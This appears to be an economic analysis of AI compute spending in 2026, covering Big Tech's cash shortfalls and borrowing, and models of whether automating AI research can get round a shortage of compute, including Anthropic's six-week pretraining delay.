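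Spending overtook cash flow, if anything slightly early. For the five companies together, this happened in the second quarter, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The four other than Oracle still had about $7 billion of combined free cash flow that quarter, a ten-year low, according to 许 in *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念*. By the third quarter those four were $25.0 billion short, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that all five together spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion from January to September. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

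Two of the companies crossed much earlier than Epoch AI's trends suggested. The third-quarter figures in the table come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

| Company | Crossing projected by Epoch AI | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
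| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet spent more cash than it took in during the second quarter, for the first time on record, according to Reuters' *Alphabet’s cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech as AI spending climbs* (2026). A European Union fine of $5.2 billion added to its cash shortfall in the third quarter, but Alphabet would have had a shortfall even without the fine.

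The gap widened quickly because spending grew faster than the trend and cash flow grew more slowly. In the third quarter the four companies' cash spending was 108% higher than a year earlier, while their operating cash flow was 10.4% higher. One quarter is weak evidence of a new trend, especially since Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Some of the extra money also went to higher prices rather than more compute. Amazon raised its 2026 spending forecast by $20 billion mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, and Microsoft expected higher chip prices to add $25 billion to its costs.

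All these companies remain very profitable, because a company pays for a datacentre upfront but deducts the cost from its profits over the years it expects to use it. If companies spent $1 trillion in the proportions that Epoch AI uses for datacentre costs, and servers and networks lasted five years and buildings twenty, the yearly deduction would be about $153 billion. Amazon could therefore report its highest operating margin ever in a quarter when its free cash flow for the past twelve months was −$42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026).

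### Borrowing, share sales and the Bank of England's warning

The companies first saved money by buying back fewer of their own shares. Buybacks by the five fell from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026. That freed $68 billion, but they have little buyback spending left to cut.

They have also borrowed much more. Advisor Perspectives puts the five companies' new debt at $136 billion in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. Even Microsoft, which could still pay for its datacentres from cash flow, sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first in US dollars since 2017. Alphabet also sold shares, raising $84.75 billion on 1 June, and the investment company Berkshire Hathaway bought another $10 billion privately, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026).

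*Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities, which would cover its third-quarter shortfall almost forty times. The shortfalls could grow quickly, though they don't mean the companies are about to run out of money. At the rate of the first nine months, the five companies generate about $724 billion in cash a year. If spending and cash flow both started at that amount and followed Epoch AI's two trends, the companies would need about $340 billion in outside funding the following year and $1 trillion the year after that.

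The Bank of England expects the largest technology companies to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. This implies total sales of roughly $3.8 trillion a year, so covering a $1 trillion shortfall with bonds alone would take about a quarter of that total. Lenders might provide that much, but probably at higher interest rates.

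The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says AI investment has supported global growth, but warns that the financing behind it has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) explains that separate companies often borrow to build datacentres, with a hyperscaler backing the loan through a lease or guarantee. The hyperscaler may have to pay if the project fails, even though the debt doesn't appear in its accounts. Several lenders could be relying on the same few guarantors without knowing it.

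The Bank of England estimates that the five hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion, or about five and a half years of their cash flow. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this total includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment. It is the amount the companies could have to pay. Much of it would buy chips and buildings they want anyway, but they would still owe the money if expected AI revenue fell.

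Shareholders have become less patient. Alphabet lost more than 12% of its market value in the week of its October results, and Meta's shares fell 7% in a day although its revenue beat forecasts. Ehsan quotes Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan, who thinks investors care "so much more" about earnings per share than about free cash flow. Even if he is right, depreciation from today's spending will reduce earnings in later years.

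### Why Amodei doesn't buy more

Developers order datacentres in advance, so they must guess their revenue before they know how useful their models will be or how quickly customers will adopt them. Patel asked Amodei why a developer that expects very powerful AI within a few years wouldn't order all the compute it can. Amodei replied that he is fairly sure of the technology but much less sure when it will earn money. He said trillions of dollars in revenue could come one year after the "country of geniuses", or two, or conceivably five.

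To illustrate the problem, Amodei described a hypothetical company that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half for research and training and half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion, or three dollars for each dollar of compute used to serve them. Its profit is therefore $50 billion, though these round numbers leave out salaries and other costs. The company has already committed to paying the whole $100 billion, so demand determines both its profit and how much compute is left for research.

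| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | −$40 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |

A company that guesses too high makes a loss but has plenty of compute for research. One that guesses too low makes a large profit but has little left with which to build its next model. In general,

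profit = C × (m − r) / (1 − m)

where C is the total compute bill, r is the share of it that goes to research, and m is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers. The company makes a profit whenever r is smaller than m. In Amodei's example m is two thirds and r is a half. Anthropic's own figures for 2025 were reportedly the other way round, with a margin of 40% and about 60% of compute going to research. The formula then gives a loss of a third of the compute bill, or about $2.3 billion.

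The faster a company expects to grow, the more it loses if its revenue arrives a year late. Suppose it buys $100 billion of compute because it expects $150 billion of revenue, but takes a year longer to reach that figure. If revenue grows 1.5-fold a year, the company takes in $100 billion and breaks even. At threefold growth it takes in $50 billion and loses $50 billion. At tenfold growth, Anthropic's rate from 2023 to 2025, it takes in $15 billion and loses $85 billion. Contracts also last for years. Amodei described an order of $1 trillion a year as a $5 trillion commitment, because it would run for five years.

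A company with too much compute could rent some of it out, as xAI did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. This works if only that company has overestimated demand, but if the whole industry has, many companies will try to rent out chips at once and prices will fall. Lenders might also help a company get through a bad year, but they would have to believe that the missing revenue would still arrive.

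Amodei's other reason is that extra compute for training brings diminishing returns. If the company in his example spent 70% of its compute on research instead of 50%, it could train a model with 1.4 times as much compute. By the corrected 2024 scaling formula, that would reduce the error above the floor by only 6%. The extra $20 billion of compute could instead serve customers who pay $60 billion. He also asked Patel whether a company would gain much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. If the company used its whole budget to train a single model, the formula gives 19% less of that error with $1 trillion than with $300 billion.

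Patel answered that the gain would matter a great deal if a competitor was buying the trillion dollars of compute. He also thought that real geniuses in a datacentre would be worth $5 trillion of compute even if no existing company wanted to hire them, since they could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei replied that ordering a year too early could still ruin the buyer. His argument is sound for a company that has to pay its bills from revenue, but much weaker for Alphabet or Microsoft, whose other businesses can support them.

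Events in 2026 suggest that underestimating demand for compute costs a company less than overestimating it. When Anthropic ran short, it bought expensive short-term compute, which contributed to its third-quarter loss, but the loss was manageable because its sales were growing so fast.

### What the spending has earned

The strongest evidence that customers will pay comes from the companies that sell AI or the compute behind it. MarketWatch reported that Anthropic's revenue rose 1,127%. If that covers the same year as the 382% increase in its compute bill, revenue grew about twelvefold while the bill grew nearly fivefold. Amodei guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat in 2026, but on these figures it had not yet slowed.

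The large cloud companies are also growing unusually fast for their size.

| Cloud business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft's Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |

The three companies together took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion more at a yearly rate. That roughly equals the yearly depreciation on $1 trillion of datacentres, though electricity, staff and interest would be extra costs. AWS alone made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter. In July the three companies had nearly $1.7 trillion of signed contracts still to fulfil, more than twice the amount a year earlier.

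Some cloud revenue is less secure than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the cloud companies' largest AI customers, and both have paid for compute partly with money from investors, including the cloud companies themselves. Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic, which also buys Amazon's cloud services. A fall in investors' confidence would therefore affect both Amazon's profits and its cloud sales. Google Cloud's growth also includes sales of Google's own chips, which bring in money on delivery but no steady income afterwards.

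Revenue from AI is still small compared with the investment. In mid-2026, AWS was earning over $25 billion a year from AI, and Azure was earning $37 billion, while Amazon and Microsoft planned capital expenditure of $390 billion for the year. This comparison makes the investment look somewhat worse than it is, because the spending pays for capacity that will earn money for years, and some of that capacity opens only in 2027 or later. The comparison also leaves out AI that companies use in their own products. Meta, for example, earns its return mainly through better-targeted advertising.

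The gains for companies that buy AI are harder to find. Patel told Amodei that if coding tools had made programmers much more productive, he would expect a wave of new software, and he didn't see one. Amodei agreed that AI could write 90% of a company's code while raising productivity by much less. The boost to global growth that the Bank of England describes doesn't show whether these companies are benefiting, because building a datacentre adds to economic output even if nobody ever makes good use of it. Investors therefore can't tell from growth during construction whether customers will benefit enough to keep paying.

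### How long compute can grow three- or fourfold a year

Total spending is now close to $1 trillion a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts 2026 spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion, and several banks expect AI spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. 王 gives an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion. Recent forecasts have been too low. Analysts raised their 2026 forecast from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

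If the cost of a gigawatt stays the same, the 40% yearly gain in calculations per watt means each dollar also buys about 40% more compute each year. With spending growing 70% a year, the amount of compute added each year should then grow about 2.4-fold annually, close to the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI has measured. For additions to grow threefold a year, companies would have to increase spending 2.1-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $4.6 trillion in 2029 and nearly $10 trillion in 2030. Fourfold growth would require over $8 trillion in 2029.

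The leading developers can grow faster than the industry only while they can take chips from other users. The table assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, can raise their combined share to half of the world's total. It also assumes that recent trends continue, with chipmakers adding 83 million H100-equivalents in 2027. That capacity would cost $1.2 trillion at the price estimated for OpenAI's Shackelford site, in line with spending forecasts for that year.

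| Yearly spending after 2027 | World total, end of 2029 | Fourfold growth lasts until | Threefold growth lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 416 million | mid-2028 | autumn 2029 |
| Grows 23% a year, like cash flow | 526 million | summer 2028 | early 2030 |
| Grows 70% a year | 805 million | autumn 2028 | after 2030 |

Fourfold growth therefore ends in 2028 in every case. More spending hardly delays that date, because the two companies' needs grow so quickly. Threefold growth could last into the 2030s, but only if the industry is spending almost $5 trillion a year by 2030. If the two companies' share were larger than half, the dates would move by months.

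Amodei's forecast for the industry is near the top of this range. He told Patel that companies were building perhaps 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this was roughly tripling each year, which would mean about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. He put the cost at $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year. The 2028 datacentres alone would then cost $1–1.5 trillion a year, and the 2029 ones $3–4.5 trillion.

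Amodei expects AI to earn trillions of dollars a year before 2030, which could pay for the datacentres he forecasts. But he also described a slower case in which revenue only reaches the low hundreds of billions in 2028. Companies that had built 100 gigawatts that year would then face a shortfall of around $1 trillion, unless other businesses such as advertising made good use of the chips. If the industry shared his caution, it would build less than he forecasts.

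王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects six large companies, the five plus SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. To recover, they need operating cash flow to grow faster than capital spending for a while. Either AI revenue must rise sharply or spending growth must slow, and on recent trends slowing spending growth seems easier.

A crash would not reduce existing compute, since a bankrupt owner's chips can keep running under a new owner. If spending halved in 2028, chipmakers would still add about 58 million H100-equivalents, increasing the world total by 42%. Developers who still had money could probably rent chips for less than before.

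### What slower growth would do to the models

Once spending stops growing and the leaders can't take a larger share, their compute grows only as fast as the total. It would grow about 1.6-fold in the first year or so, with the rate falling towards 1.4-fold a year as chips improve. A hundredfold increase would take almost fourteen years at 1.4-fold a year, compared with just under three at the fivefold yearly growth in training-run compute since 2020.

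Models would improve faster than this suggests, because better methods also help. The table shows how long developers would take to halve the error above the floor if, as assumed earlier, methods make training three times as efficient each year.

| Case | Growth in compute | Growth in effective compute | Years to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5× a year | 15× a year | 1.4 |
| Spending flat, methods improve as before | 1.4× a year | 4.2× a year | 2.7 |
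| Spending flat, some gains from methods depend on scale | 1.4× a year | 2.9× a year | 3.7 |

The last row uses the earlier example based on Gundlach and colleagues' findings, in which new inventions contribute a gain of only 1.85-fold a year and the rest comes from using existing methods at larger scale. When compute grows slowly, most of the gain from scale disappears. The same progress in pretraining would then take more than two and a half times as long as on the recent trend, even if researchers kept inventing at the same rate.

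Developers could temporarily offset some of the slowdown by training for longer. A 300-day run uses three times as much compute as a 100-day run on the same chips, and a company that no longer expects much better hardware next year has less reason to finish quickly. Nvidia might also have to accept lower profit margins when its customers stopped increasing their orders, so each dollar would buy more chips. Both would be one-time gains. Chipmakers also fund research from their sales, so if sales stopped growing, the yearly 40% improvement might become harder to sustain.

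## Whether AI research can get round a shortage of compute

If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a developer that runs short of chips might make up for it with better methods. That works only if researchers, human or AI, can improve methods without running proportionally more experiments, which also need chips. The one attempt to measure this produced two opposite results. AI now does a large share of the research work at Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell how much faster its models are improving as a result. Automating research could also make compute a tighter limit than it is today.

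### Two inputs and a ceiling

Economists can treat research as production with two inputs: labour, from people or AI systems, and compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine them in a standard formula:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%.

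Suppose that compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1 and have equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to 2 / (1/K + 1/L). If labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, 1/L approaches zero and output at most doubles. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a job that is half thinking and half experiments. With an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no ceiling.

| Research labour, with compute unchanged | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
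|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.46× |
| 10× | 1.82× | 3.16× | 4.33× |
| 100× | 1.98× | 10× | 30× |
| unlimited | 2× | unlimited | unlimited |

When labour only doubles, the three cases are hard to tell apart, so a company that has had a modest boost from AI learns little about what a hundred times more AI labour would do. An elasticity below 1 limits output, but the limit can be high. With equal weights, output can't exceed 2 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 times at 0.8 or 512 times at 0.9.

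Whitfill and Wu then ask whether AI could improve itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, which they call a software-only intelligence explosion. Better methods make each AI researcher cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more of them, and they in turn look for better methods:

rate of improvement in methods = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the methods and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as methods improve. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

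If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, only the labour share of λ counts, so φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1. For example, with φ at 0.4, λ at 0.8 and equal weights, the sum is 1.2 when the elasticity is above 1 and 0.8 when it is exactly 1, so an explosion happens only in the first case. If the elasticity is below 1, φ itself must exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

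### Opposite answers from the same data

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They recorded staff numbers, wages, training compute and the rental price of chips, and measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They assumed that AI did none of the research in those years.

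In the baseline version, which uses total research compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became far cheaper relative to wages, companies bought so much more of it that wages took a smaller share of research spending. By this estimate, compute and labour replace each other easily, so AI researchers could keep improving methods without more chips.

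The alternative version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of experiments a company can afford is then its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. But companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

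Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That fraction may be much too low, because Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about nine times the compute of its final runs. The error would not affect the estimates if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

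Assuming that research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute especially weakens the near-zero estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. The estimate then depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices, and does not reflect how companies actually divided their chips between experiments and final runs.

The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating chip prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold they consider crucial. The difference may be small in practice, since with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at nearly 300 times the starting output. The optimistic and pessimistic answers differ because they make different assumptions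 about how large experiments need to be, which can't be tested with the data.

### Whether experiments can shrink

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, is among those who think compute would hold back automated research less than the pessimistic estimate implies. Researchers can learn from small experiments and choose experiments more carefully, and more efficient inference lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

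Researchers could get much more out of limited compute by running smaller experiments. If OpenAI had used half of its end-of-2025 compute for research for a year, it would have had about 7.6 billion chip-hours, enough for 31 experiments the size of Grok 4's training run or 31,000 experiments a thousandth of that size. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a multiplier for how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. A constant multiplier changes neither their estimates nor the ceiling. But if AI researchers became ten times better at extrapolating, the effect would be the same as giving the company ten times as many chips for experiments.

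The objection is that some results appear only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer and Khatri and colleagues with some reinforcement learning recipes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that also supports this objection. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, but their solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

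Efficiency gains don't obviously solve this problem. A method that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed to train a model as good as today's best. If the developer then trains a better model with the same chips, experiments near the new frontier need as much compute as they did before. As Whitfill and Wu point out, the number of these experiments stays the same unless the developer devotes a larger share of its chips to them.

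Anthropic has some evidence on whether AI models can choose experiments well. It took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off in an unhelpful direction and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion to the researcher's own choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models could save a researcher from some wasted experiments, but their judgement was still well short of the researchers' best.

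AI can also make an experiment's code run faster. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these speedups as gains in real training, because the starting program left so much room for improvement. Code that engineers have tuned for years has less room for improvement. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Whitfill and Wu cite, cut the training time of Google's own language models by 1%.

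Cheaper inference helps in a different way, by allowing more AI researchers to run. In the formula, this raises L and leaves K unchanged, so if the elasticity is low, it only brings research closer to the ceiling. Running AI researchers also uses chips that could have run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate possible bottlenecks, along with human labour wherever AI can do only part of the job. Some more optimistic models omit most of these bottlenecks. Tadepalli, for example, studies when AI labour can replace human labour and explicitly sets aside shortages of compute for training and experiments.

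Anthropic expects automating AI research to make compute more important. It writes that if AI systems could design their own successors, the pace of progress would depend entirely on the available compute and on how quickly the systems found efficiencies. Today, a shortage of good researchers can mean that chips are used poorly. With plenty of automated researchers, there would be more worthwhile experiments than the available chips could run.

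### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this measure, along with others that cover human oversight of AI agents and the division of compute. In a securities filing in October, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

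Anthropic's earlier figure, over 80% in May, was Claude's share of the lines that staff merged into the company's production code. The company considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically.

Neither percentage measures how fast research is going. If Claude instantly did 26% of the work people used to do, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 1.35 times. That calculation also assumes that people would otherwise have done the work, which often isn't true. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it.

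Lines of code are an even poorer guide. Anthropic's engineers each merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. For the third quarter it reported more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two counts may not cover quite the same code, but a fivefold gain in productivity in three months is implausible. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. People also still have to review the code, which Anthropic says has become a bottleneck.

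In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, because earlier research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Redwood Research assumes that progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which is the formula above with an elasticity of 1. Staff who did everything four times as fast, with no extra compute for experiments, would then improve methods 2.14 times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to methods and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The table also includes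 the other exponents that Redwood considers somewhat plausible and the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5.

| Assumption | Progress in methods | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Labour^0.7 × compute^0.3 | 2.64× | 2.09× |
| Labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 | 2.14× | 1.76× |
| Labour^0.3 × compute^0.7 | 1.52× | 1.34× |
| Elasticity of 0.5, equal weights | 1.60× | 1.40× |

Redwood doesn't believe that staff were working four times as fast. In April it guessed about 1.55 times, which by its formula would speed up overall progress by only 18%. It calculates that staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast to double overall progress. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour would double it, because methods could improve at most twice as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.67 times as fast. If methods account for 41% of progress, as in the earlier example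 with threefold yearly gains, then even by Redwood's formula, staff working four times as fast would make overall progress only 1.47 times as fast.

Amodei wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. But Anthropic's spending on compute had also grown nearly fivefold in a year, so faster progress could come from more chips as well as from more AI labour. The best independent check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

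In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. AI may therefore be speeding up research considerably, though the size of the effect remains unknown. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

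### Six weeks without a large training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend) and to protect its parameters from theft. No safety incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

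Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The two statements can both be right, because Amodei is comparing Anthropic's next model with its rivals' models, while the forecast is about dangerous capabilities that are probably some models further ahead.

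The forecast is so low because it assumes that other research continues. Redwood describes its formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures model. In that model, labour and compute for experiments improve methods, and large training runs contribute separately. During the six weeks, staff and AI agents can keep testing ideas in smaller experiments, perhaps with some of the chips that the large run would have used. When the run starts, it can use what they have found.

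If methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve by about 13% during a six-week delay. A training run that would have taken 100 days then needs only 88 for the same result, so it finishes 30 days late instead of 42. At Ho's higher guess of tenfold a year, it finishes 19 days late. Later models lose even less, because the research behind them never stopped. They mainly lose the help that the delayed model would have given researchers in the meantime.

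The forecast also assumes that small experiments are a good guide to large runs. If researchers need full-scale results to know what to try next, they will spend some of the six weeks on ideas that don't work at that size, and the delay will be longer than forecast. Lifland thinks the model underestimates the delay, but only slightly. The estimate follows from assumptions about how research works, so it isn't evidence that large runs matter little. Moving 100 people to other work should also slow research, regardless of what happens to the chips.

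Another measure, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are fairly small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Yet by these estimates a repeated two-week wait has several times the effect of a single six-week delay to pretraining, because it holds back the AI researchers every time a better model appears.

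Lifland and his colleagues, who made the forecast, still treat compute as important. To slow AI down, they would rather cap the compute that companies may use for research and development than block particular models until safety measures catch up, as Amodei proposes. A cap would limit the small experiments that could continue while those models were blocked.
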